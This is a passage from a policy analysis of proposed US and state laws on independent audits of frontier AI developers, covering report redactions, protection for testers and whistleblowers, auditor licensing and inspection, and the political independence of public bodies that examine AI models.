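The exception for risk-prevention mechanisms is the most dangerous to an honest report. A verifier's job is to judge whether those mechanisms are adequate, so nearly every important criticism will be about one. A careful redaction would hide how to get past a faulty filter without hiding that the filter was faulty, but a broad one would hide both. The bill should state that a verifier's overall conclusion and the seriousness of each failure always stay public. Amodei has promised something similar, not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but the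 bill has no such rule.

The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can challenge a redaction as too broad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide whether the redaction is justified and may read the full report in private. The bill doesn't say what happens if the developer loses. The developer could presumably face the ordinary fine for failing to publish a proper version, but the bill doesn't expressly require a corrected one.

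The verifier can't start a challenge to the redactions, even though it knows what the developer removed. Journalists and researchers can't either, and the bill exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests. A state attorney general can, but may have to guess what was redacted, since the bill guarantees only the two federal officials access to the unredacted report. If both officials were friendly to the developer, a redaction the verifier knew was excessive could survive. Letting the verifier object, and having someone outside the Commerce Department decide, would make that less likely.

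This procedure applies only to verifiers' reports. The bill provides no way to challenge redactions in a compliance audit, and developers have more freedom to redact those audits because the "reasonably necessary" limit does not apply. The Under Secretary could partly address this, since the bill allows regulations on how developers make and justify redactions in both kinds of report.

### Testers and whistleblowers

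Independent researchers often lack the permission that auditors have to test a developer's systems. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a researcher who looks for weaknesses may lose her account or face a lawsuit. An evaluator whose contract has ended faces the same risks if it checks whether the developer fixed the problems found during the evaluation.

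American law gives such testers limited protection. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research, meaning testing intended to find and fix flaws without causing harm. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and a later administration can withdraw it. It also concerns the security of computer systems, so it may not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

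A firmer rule would forbid developers from suing testers or closing their accounts if the testers stayed within published limits. Those limits could, for example, require testers to avoid other people's data, report dangerous flaws privately and wait a set time before publishing. Developers could still stop criminals posing as researchers, because criminals would have trouble showing they had stayed within the limits.

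Employees of audit firms face a different risk. A junior analyst might see her boss delete a serious finding after a call from the developer. Her duty of confidentiality to the client may discourage her from telling anyone, and her employer may dismiss her if she does. Rules on access and publication would not restore the finding, because the firm itself removed it.

The FRONTIER Act would not protect her from retaliation. She could use its confidential channel for members of the public, but that channel is for "critical safety incidents", such as the theft of model weights or loss of control of a model, which do not include the softening of an audit report. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could ignore reports from the public.

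Existing laws might protect her in some cases. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report fraud against shareholders, and in 2014 the US Supreme Court ruled that it also covers employees of a listed company's private contractors. The analyst might therefore be protected if she reported that a listed developer had misled its investors, but probably not if she reported only a danger to the public. European law is broader, because the EU's whistleblower directive covers people who work for contractors and the AI Act extends the directive to reports of AI Act breaches.

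Congress could extend whistleblower protection to everyone who works on an AI audit, including subcontractors. To be useful, the law would have to override confidentiality agreements when someone reports to a regulator, and bind the developer as well as the audit firm. Otherwise, a developer could ask the firm to remove a critical analyst, and the firm could call it a routine staffing change. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, once an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the employer must prove that it would have punished her even without the report. An AI audit law would need the same rule, because an analyst can rarely prove what her employer and its client said in private.

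## Licensing, inspecting and removing auditors

If an audit firm deletes a serious finding from its own report, outsiders cannot see what is missing. A public authority may discover the omission if it licenses auditors, inspects their finished work and can expel firms that audit badly. The American schemes have much more detailed rules for admitting auditors than for checking them afterwards.

| | FRONTIER Act (proposed) | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Connecticut pilot |
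|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor gets | A licence to assess very large developers | The title of independent verification organization | The right to sell audits of AI controls needed under state law | Approval as one of at most five verifiers |
| Start | Licensing rules due 180 days after enactment | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Registry due by 1 January 2029 | 1 October 2027, ending 31 March 2031 |
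| Test at entry | Independence from the AI industry; an adequate assessment plan | Expertise, independence and control of conflicts | None; the auditor files information and pays a fee | No fixed test; the state judges each application |
| Later checks | Access to reports and supporting material on request; repeat assessments | Yearly report by the verifier | Investigation after a complaint | Yearly report and shared data |
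| Removal if a verified model proves unsafe | Required, unless the verifier had flagged the fault | Not a listed ground | Not a listed ground | Allowed, if the harm reveals a serious flaw in the verifier's methods |

Virginia has so far only ordered a study. Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) requires a report by 1 November 2026 on whether a framework for verifiers is feasible, and the state budgeted $25,000 for the work (Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026)). The Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). That may be optimistic, because the Act directs the commission to consider licensing only if it first recommends a framework.

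### Entry tests and registration

Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, an applicant for a verifier's license must submit a plan describing the tests it will use, how it will prescribe and check repairs, how it will keep up with new models, and who will do the work. The Under Secretary must then find that "every element" of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the verifier assesses reach the bill's acceptable level of safety. No verifier can honestly promise that, so the Under Secretary would have to either reject every applicant or treat the finding as a formality. A better test would be whether a verifier following the plan is likely to detect serious failures.

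California's SB 813 is looser. According to the final text on GovBuddy, the state's Government Operations Agency must "consider" whether an applicant meets criteria such as technical expertise and independence, and the applicant proposes its own benchmarks and metrics. An earlier version, summarised by the California State Assembly, would have created a state commission to write standards for assessing AI systems. The enacted law relies on working groups to help identify standards, and these must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Competitors may expose each other's self-serving arguments, but they all benefit if audits are easy to pass. The 2028 deadline applies only to the criteria, so the agency could meet it without designating any verifiers.

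AB 1405 requires auditors to register but does not require them to pass a test of competence. They supply their contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and a document explaining their procedures (CalMatters). The state must announce that registration is not an endorsement, but auditors must display their registration numbers in all their advertisements, and customers may mistake the numbers for an endorsement.

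Even a simple registry can be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an agency estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill. If 50 registered auditors split that cost equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a small evaluator might not register. The law caps fees at the cost of running the system but doesn't require them to cover all of it, so the legislature could subsidise small firms.

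### The case for competing verifiers

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, make the main argument for licensing private verifiers. They argue that governments cannot write technical rules for AI fast enough, and that companies that write their own rules don't answer to voters. Like Fathom, they want governments to set the required outcomes and licensed private regulators to compete to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

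In their model, companies choose a regulator by price and efficiency, and can switch. They can't choose one for its leniency, because a regulator that misses the government's targets loses its licence. Competition therefore improves safety only if the government enforces the licence conditions. Hadfield seems to accept this. She and Freedman, the head of Fathom, write in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that private governance cannot replace what only governments can do.

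The policy writer Dean Ball proposes a licensing scheme that he compares to bank supervision. *Liability for misuse of models* quotes passages in which companies overseen by a licensed private verifier get protection from lawsuits, and all of them lose it if the government revokes the verifier's licence. This gives companies a reason to avoid a careless verifier. It also makes the government hesitate to revoke a licence, because doing so would punish all of the verifier's clients. Ball now works at OpenAI, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026).

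AI Frontiers objects that developers' money would tempt verifiers to lower their standards. Hadfield and Clark's answer is persuasive where the government can measure results. With self-driving cars, one of their examples, officials could compare the accident rates of different regulators' clients. Catastrophes are too rare for such comparisons. Suppose a careful verifier keeps each client's risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year, and a careless one lets it rise to 1 in 100. If the careless verifier assesses two developers for five years, there is a 90% chance that neither has a catastrophe and the verifier's record looks perfect.

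Hadfield and Clark suggest that a group of experts judge whether a verifier's testing justifies high confidence that a model resists misuse for biological weapons. This is sensible, but the experts would be judging the verifier's methods rather than its results.

Connecticut also departs from their model in who defines acceptable risk. Fathom, which campaigned for the pilot and says it takes no corporate donations, describes a system in which the state sets the safety goals. But under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, including metrics and targets, and the consumer-protection department decides whether to approve the applicant. Five verifiers could each use a different definition, and a developer could choose the verifier with the loosest one. The department could prevent this by requiring a single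 definition for each type of harm.

Developers also gain little by taking part. A developer can use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues over injury or property damage, and not if it ignored a repair the verifier required. The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after the pilot begins. By then the state may know whether companies want verification, but probably not whether it prevents harm.

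### Inspecting finished audits

The PCAOB, the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, shows how an authority can judge auditors' methods. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least every three years. Inspectors pick some audits at random and others because they look risky. They read the working papers, interview the audit team and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion when it signed.

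The board found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, down from 46% the year before. At the four largest American firms, the figure was 20%. These rates overstate how common bad audits are, because inspectors seek out risky audits and a poorly supported opinion can still be right. But these firms follow detailed standards and expect to be inspected. AI auditors have neither advantage, so their first inspections may well go worse.

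Some evidence suggests that inspections improve audits. For years, several foreign governments stopped the board from inspecting auditors in their countries. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared those auditors with foreign auditors the board could inspect. The auditors it could inspect warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. The countries also differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

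The board's public reports do not name the audited companies, and its criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes them within a year. This secrecy encourages firms to cooperate, but it leaves investors unsure which audits to distrust. Politicians have also tried to bring the board under closer control, but its methods would work in any independent authority.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary inspect in a similar way, because verifiers would have to hand over unredacted reports and supporting material on request. But the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to request them, and it doesn't set up licensing for the auditors who check compliance. Under AB 1405, auditors give their reports to the client, not the state, and the agency can investigate only after someone complains. There are only about six large developers, so an authority could inspect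 every audit every year, and a law should require it to.

### Repeating part of the work

Working papers can look thorough even when a test was done badly, so inspectors also need to repeat some tests without warning. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG executives obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly through former PCAOB employees whom the firm had hired. Staff then reviewed the papers for those audits again before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

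An authority that inspects every AI audit can still keep secret which findings it will check. Suppose an audit checks 120 claims, and inspectors repeat 12 of those checks, chosen at random after the auditor has sealed its file. If the auditor falsified 10 of the results, the inspectors have about a two-in-three chance of picking at least one. If it falsified only one, the chance is 10%. Random checks are therefore good at catching sloppy habits but likely to miss a single corrupt decision, so inspectors should also repeat every test that could have stopped a release.

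### Complaints about auditors

Colleagues may know about misconduct that inspectors miss. California's AB 1405 lets anyone report a registered auditor online, and the state must keep each report while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterward. It also prohibits audit firms from preventing employees from reporting violations or punishing those who do. An analyst who reported her boss for deleting a finding would have more protection under AB 1405 than under the FRONTIER Act.

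The California Board of Accountancy, rather than the agency, investigates complaints about accountants. This avoids duplication, but an accounting firm and a specialist evaluator could receive different penalties for the same conduct.

Developers could also use complaints to harass a strict auditor. The authority could limit the damage to an honest auditor's reputation by publishing only the complaints it upholds.

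### Breast implants that passed every visit

From 1997, the German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP had chosen the firm from the EU's list of approved certifiers. For years, PIP secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of approved medical silicone. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures. About 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

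TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never examined the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants. The founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that his staff had hidden the evidence before inspections. But PIP's invoices would have shown that it was buying far too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold.

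In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act on signs that a device might not comply. An authority checking whether TÜV Rheinland had met its legal duties might therefore have seen no reason to remove it. EU law now requires unannounced visits at least once every five years, with tests on a sample of devices.

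The FRONTIER Act would improve on the old European rules by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models prove unsafe, even if the verifier followed its plan. But someone would first have to discover the problem. AI auditors could do the equivalent of checking the silicone invoices by comparing a developer's list of models with its bills for computing power. A large bill with no matching model would suggest that the developer had left something off the list.

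### Delegating safety approval to Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some manufacturers' employees approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for Boeing's 737 MAX to the company, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

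The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report found that some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had known about a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to the software and called the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that those employees told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey cited in the report, 39% of the company's FAA representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

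A licensed verifier would be more independent than these employees, since the developer could not promote or dismiss the verifier's staff. But the FAA's other weakness, its limited ability to oversee the work it delegated, could easily recur in AI. An office of a little over 40 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing staff working under the delegation, and the FAA did not fully understand how powerful the software had become. The Under Secretary's office would also know much less about each developer than the verifiers did. It would need enough technical staff to run some tests itself, because otherwise it could not tell whether a verifier's confident assessment was sound.

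In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each new company employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and banned company managers from interfering with those employees' work. An AI authority could likewise approve lead auditors individually. It could then bar one person for bad work without closing the whole firm.

### Whether losing a licence is a real threat

The FRONTIER Act would require revoking a verifier's license if its plan was misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, if its independence was compromised, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. The Act would also require revocation if models the verifier approved fall short of the acceptable level of safety, unless the verifier shows that it reported the fault and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make.

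This exception rewards honest warnings but could also reward defensive ones. A verifier might list 80 possible weaknesses in every report so that it could later point to the right one. The important warning would then be hard to find. Requiring verifiers to rank their findings and state which ones should stop a release would make this tactic less useful.

The larger problem is that an official may be afraid to revoke a licence when there are few verifiers. Suppose two firms each assess three of the six developers. If one loses its licence, three developers have no verifier, and the bill gives them no grace period to find another. Read strictly, the bill would let the government fine each of them daily even though they were not at fault. The Under Secretary could avoid this by never making the finding that triggers revocation, so mandatory revocation could discourage the Under Secretary from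 looking closely.

Accounting shows that an auditor is harder to remove when few others can replace it. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four large international audit firms. Three years later, KPMG admitted to helping clients evade taxes, and prosecutors agreed to defer charges. Many observers believed the prosecutors feared reducing the four firms to three. By contrast, in 2024 the SEC permanently barred BF Borgers, a small firm that it accused of running a "sham audit mill". Its hundreds of clients had to find new auditors, but they had plenty to choose from.

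Tighter entry rules can cause the same problem. After the PIP scandal, the EU set stricter requirements for medical device certifiers, and too few qualified in time. In 2023 it gave manufacturers until 2027 or 2028 to move existing devices to the new rules, partly because it feared device shortages.

Hadfield and Clark recognise that the threat of removal must be realistic, so they suggest limiting each regulator's market share and making it easy for companies to switch. But easy switching also helps a developer drop a strict verifier. A better rule would let developers switch mid-term only when the authority has suspended their verifier, and would require a replacement to be already vetted and ready to start.

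Penalties short of removal would help too. In 2019 the FAA took back from Boeing the job of issuing final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX planes, and it began to return part of that job in 2025. It never withdrew Boeing's whole delegation. An AI authority could stop a verifier from judging cybersecurity while letting it continue its other work, or bar it from taking new clients. The Connecticut General Assembly allows suspension as well as revocation. AB 1405 gives auditors written notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest their removal, which protects a strict auditor from a hasty decision. But it sets no waiting period before a removed auditor can register again.

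### How immunity weakens the threat of lawsuits

If an authority is reluctant to remove a bad verifier, lawsuits could provide another deterrent. The FRONTIER Act almost eliminates that deterrent by letting victims sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. If a cyberattack destroyed $5 billion of property without hurting anyone, nobody could sue the verifier.

The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. A victim would have to prove that the verifier intended to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification, and ignored a risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. A verifier that followed the bill and the Under Secretary's guidance would be protected whatever its intentions. Victims also could not demand the verifier's documents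 until the court had ruled on any early request to dismiss the case. They would have to describe what the verifier was thinking without seeing its files, and the public report might be heavily redacted.

In the PIP case, the Paris Court of Appeal held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, and the women who sued it did not have to show that it intended any harm. Under the FRONTIER Act's rules, negligence would not have been enough for their claim to succeed.

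Immunity also lasts after a verifier loses its licence, as long as it was licensed when it made the assessment. The bill's section on verifiers forbids them to lie in their reports but sets no fine for it, although the general law against false statements to the government might apply. Losing its licence is therefore almost the only penalty a verifier faces under the bill.

Immunity can have a large effect. In the earlier example of an auditor tempted to soften its findings, honesty was in the auditor's interest if the chance of exposure was above 20%. If immunity halved the auditor's loss from exposure, the chance would have to exceed 40%.

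Verifiers need some protection from claims over a catastrophe, and a cap on damages would provide it without excusing carelessness. Germany, for example, caps an auditor's liability to a listed client for ordinary negligence at €16 million per audit. Insurers can price a limited risk, and the premiums would give verifiers a reason to work carefully.

### Signs that an auditor has lost independence

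An authority could require auditors to keep records that show several warning signs before a disaster or a confession. Each sign can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Where to look | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Findings soften between draft and final report with no new evidence | Dated drafts and the developer's comments | The draft contained errors |
| Results cluster just on the passing side of a limit | Test data across several audits | The developer designs its models to meet the limit |
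| The auditor stops reporting refused requests | Request logs | The developer has become more open |
| The auditor relies increasingly on the developer's own tests | Working papers | The tests are the best available |
| One client supplies a growing share of income | Yearly accounts | Other clients have left the market |
| Staff join the developer soon after favourable reports | Employment records | Few other employers need their skills |

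Inspectors can learn more from the direction of an auditor's mistakes than from their number. Suppose they repeat an auditor's tests and find eight errors, all in the developer's favour. If honest errors were equally likely in either direction, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. But honest auditors miss problems more often than they invent them, and missed problems favour the developer. If 70% of errors by all auditors favour the developer, the chance rises to about 6%. That is too high to justify revoking the licence, but the pattern is a good reason to send a second auditor.

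## Protecting public audit bodies from political pressure

An authority that licenses and inspects auditors can come under pressure from the politicians who appoint its head and approve its budget. Lawmakers have six standard ways to limit that pressure. These methods work best together, because a government that can't dismiss an official may still be able to cut the authority's budget or abolish it.

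A founding statute helps protect a public audit body from political pressure. If a minister created the body, a later minister can rename, merge or close it just as easily, but if a statute created it, the government has to win a vote in the legislature first. Shared appointment also helps, because no single politician picks the head, though the post can stay empty if the politicians who share the power disagree.

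Fixed terms let officials expect to stay past the next election, and staggered terms stop a new government from replacing a whole board at once. If a five-member board has five-year terms and one seat falls vacant each year, a new president must wait until the third year to appoint a majority. Without for-cause removal protection, however, the president could dismiss the members and fill their seats immediately.

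If a public audit body is funded outside the yearly budget, such as by a levy, politicians can't punish it for an unwelcome finding by cutting its funds in the next budget. But this works only if the head of the body is willing to take the money. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, gets its funds from the Federal Reserve rather than through a yearly vote. In February 2025, its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

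A ban on instructions in individual cases stops ministers from dictating what the audit body concludes about a particular company, while still letting them set general policy. This is the hardest protection to enforce, because a minister can give instructions by phone without leaving a record. A law can help by requiring officials to log and publish any contact from politicians about a pending case.

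### The US Comptroller General

The Comptroller General heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress. When the post falls vacant, a commission of congressional leaders from both parties recommends candidates. The president nominates someone and the Senate must consent. The term is 15 years, longer than any president can serve, and cannot be renewed, so the Comptroller General has no reason to please politicians in the hope of reappointment.

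The president can't dismiss the Comptroller General. Congress can, either by impeachment or by a joint resolution for a cause listed in law, such as neglect of duty, but it has never done so. This arrangement also leaves the office with little power to compel anyone. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so the Comptroller General could not order spending cuts.

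GAO's weak point is its budget, which Congress sets every year. In 2025 GAO found several times that the Trump administration had illegally withheld money that Congress had approved. That June, House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget almost in half, from $812 million to about $415 million. The same bill would have cut the Library of Congress by about 10%, so general cost-cutting doesn't explain the size of GAO's cut. Congress restored the full amount in November. A month later Gene Dodaro's term as Comptroller General ended without a confirmed successor, and a senior GAO official took over as acting head.

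### A European regulator that ruled against the Commission

The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces privacy law against the EU's own institutions. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, jointly appoint the supervisor for five years from a list drawn up by the Commission. Only the EU's Court of Justice can dismiss the supervisor, and only for serious misconduct or no longer meeting the job's requirements. The supervisor may not seek or take instructions from anyone. The office has its own heading in the EU budget.

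In March 2024 the supervisor found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke data protection law and ordered it to fix the problem. The Commission challenged the decision in court but also changed its practices, and the supervisor closed the case in July 2025. An office inside the Commission could hardly have given it such an order.

Joint appointment has led to deadlock, however. After the supervisor's term ended in December 2024, the Parliament and the Council backed different candidates, so the incumbent stayed on as a caretaker. A caretaker who wants another term has a reason to avoid offending either institution.

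Governments can also get around protections against removal by abolishing the post. Hungary closed the office of its data protection commissioner at the end of 2011, almost three years before his term was due to end, and gave the work to a new authority. In 2014, more than two years after he lost the post, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this broke EU law, because officials who fear an early end to their term may defer to the government to avoid it.

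### How the AI bodies compare

None of the three main public bodies that examine frontier models has comparable protection. The new American licensing official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would not have it either.

| Body | Legal basis | Who appoints the head | Who can remove the head | Money | Instructions in individual cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Statute | President and Senate, from a list by congressional leaders | Congress, for stated causes | Yearly vote | The president cannot give them |
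| European Data Protection Supervisor | EU regulation | Parliament and Council | Court of Justice, for stated causes | Own heading in the yearly EU budget | Banned |
| US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | Departmental decision | The administration | The administration, at will | $10 million a year | Allowed |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministerial decision | Its government department | Its department, under civil service rules | About $80 million a year | Allowed |
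| EU AI Office | Commission decision; tasks in the AI Act | The Commission | The Commission, under its staff rules | Part of the Commission's budget | National governments cannot give them; the Commission can |
| Under Secretary for AI Security (proposed) | Statute | Commerce Secretary | No protection | No fund of its own, apart from registration fees | Allowed |

### The White House and the American centre

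A commerce secretary created CAISI in 2023 and another changed its name and mission in 2025, each acting without an act of Congress. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Political control over the centre has grown since April. That month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science policy chief Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it, according to a report by The Information summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The administration also hired and fired a director within days in April, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July.

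Arvind Raman has been acting head since then, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). He also directs the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had announced his confirmation only two weeks earlier (NIST, 2026), so he was new to both jobs. A part-time head may have little time to defend the centre against the White House.

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal arrangement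 is harder for Congress or a court to examine, because there may be no written order.

*Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) reports that Clayton will lead a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI. According to Reuters, his task includes keeping the United States ahead in AI. A test that delayed a leading American model could conflict with that goal.

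There is no public evidence that anyone has altered the centre's findings. But the centre has stopped publishing its reports, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone had. Members of Congress began asking in August why it had stopped. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, and said in a statement that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science and technology advisers. Staff departures might also partly explain why the centre stopped publishing.

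Some people welcome the move because it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre could use the money, since auditing six developers once at a moderate depth would cost at least 60% of its yearly budget. The White House also has good reason to learn quickly about a model that could attack power grids. But the centre could send its results to the White House and Congress at the same time, without giving either control over its staff.

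### Britain's institute and the EU's office

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no more legal independence than the American centre, but its budget is about eight times as large, according to the Associated Press. Funding therefore depends more on whether a government values the work than on the body's legal status. A government that stopped valuing the institute's work could cut its budget or close it without asking Parliament to repeal a law.

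In February 2025, ministers renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. That was a legitimate choice of priorities, but ministers could also use their power over its remit to end work that embarrassed a company they wanted to attract. The institute's leaders are also close to the government. Its interim director in 2025, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became the prime minister's AI adviser that year.

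The government said in November 2024 that it would legislate to make the institute a separate body, but a year later it had not introduced a bill. Parliament could model the new body on the Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes independent forecasts of the public finances. The chancellor needs a parliamentary committee's consent to appoint or dismiss that office's chair. Unlike the US Congress, Parliament faces no constitutional barrier to such a rule.

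The EU AI Office has more power than either institute, because the AI Act allows the Commission to demand information and fine developers. The Commission formed the office in 2024 from an existing directorate, whose director, Lucilla Sioli, became its head. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, which gives the office some protection from national politicians. But its staff work for the commissioners, who must approve any fine and who also negotiate trade deals and promote European industry.

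A competition case shows how those roles can conflict. In September 2025, according to press reports, the Commission held back a planned fine on Google after its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, raised concerns during tariff talks with the United States. The Commission announced a €2.95 billion fine a few days later, so any interference did little damage. Still, the case suggests that a trade dispute could also delay a penalty against an American AI developer.

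Moving the AI Office into a separate agency would help, but EU law limits how much discretion the Commission can hand over. In 2014 the Court of Justice upheld the EU securities regulator's power to ban certain trades in emergencies because the law defined that power narrowly. An AI agency could probably examine models and publish findings if the law defined those powers in a similarly narrow way, but the Commission might have to keep the decision to impose large fines.

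### The end of removal protection for US regulators

For most of the past century, Congress could protect the heads of regulatory commissions from dismissal. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over policy differences, although the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died soon after, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so its members did not have to answer to the president. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Congress then created many more agencies, assuming they would have some independence.

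The Court first limited an auditing body's protection from removal in *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), a case about the PCAOB. The SEC could remove board members only for good cause, and the president was understood to be able to remove SEC commissioners only for good cause. The Court held that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control. It struck down the board members' protection but left the board in place, and since then the SEC has been able to dismiss them at will.

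The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) removed the protection for the FTC. In March 2025 Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the commission's last two Democrats, because their service didn't fit his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for him 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency uses executive power when it enforces a law against private parties, and that the president must be free to remove anyone who wields that power. He wrote that executive power includes writing binding rules, deciding cases within the agency and suing companies.

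A federal AI regulator would need at least some of these powers. If Congress created an AI safety commission and protected its members from dismissal, the courts would probably strike down the protection and keep the commission, as they did with the PCAOB. The president would then control an agency that Congress had made powerful only because it expected the agency to be independent. Congress could guard against this by providing that the commission loses its licensing powers if a court strikes down the protection. But that would give developers a reason to challenge the protection in court.

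The ruling did not settle every official's position. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's distinct history. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes that ruling as narrow and says it faulted the administration for not letting the governor argue her case. On either reading, an AI regulator could not easily claim the exception, since its work has no roots in the national banks of the early republic.

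The Court also acknowledged that some offices hold no executive power, which is more useful for AI audits. It cited an earlier case that described powers "of an investigative and informative nature" as aids to Congress in making laws. GAO fits that description. Congress could probably create a protected office that examined AI developers and published its findings, as long as other officials granted licences, imposed fines and ordered models off the market. The office might have trouble gaining access to a company that refused to cooperate, because forcing the company to grant it could count as enforcement.

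### Quorums and votes

Congress can still control how agencies make decisions. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate confirmation, quorums and supermajority votes among Congress's options, and warns that such rules can slow an agency down or stop it from acting at all.

A supermajority voting rule could fail to protect an auditor from political pressure. Suppose an AI commission has five seats, the president's party may hold only three, and every decision needs four votes. If the president fires the two minority members, the other three can't approve anything. That would prevent them from punishing a company the president dislikes, but also from publishing a finding against one the president favours.

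Congress could avoid this by making publication automatic unless four members voted to block it. Dismissing members would then make a report harder to suppress. Each yearly inspection could likewise go ahead unless four members voted to cancel it. The president could still appoint new members who shared his views, but he would need the Senate's help if appointments required its confirmation.

A rule that only requires the president to explain a dismissal gives auditors weaker protection. Federal law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice, with detailed reasons, before removing an inspector general, the official who investigates wrongdoing inside a department. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them without that notice. A federal judge ruled in September that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

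According to Сизов, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has called for an independent standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The president doesn't appoint or dismiss FINRA's directors. But in 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. A private AI body would face a similar limit, so a government official could still overturn its most serious penalties. It would also depend on the industry it supervised.

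### The attempt to abolish the PCAOB

The PCAOB has a founding statute and its own levy, but it was nearly abolished in 2025. In May the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill with a section that would have moved the board's work into the SEC within a year and ended the levy. Supporters argued that the board duplicated the SEC's work. Opponents feared that experienced inspectors would leave and that agreements to inspect auditors abroad would lapse.

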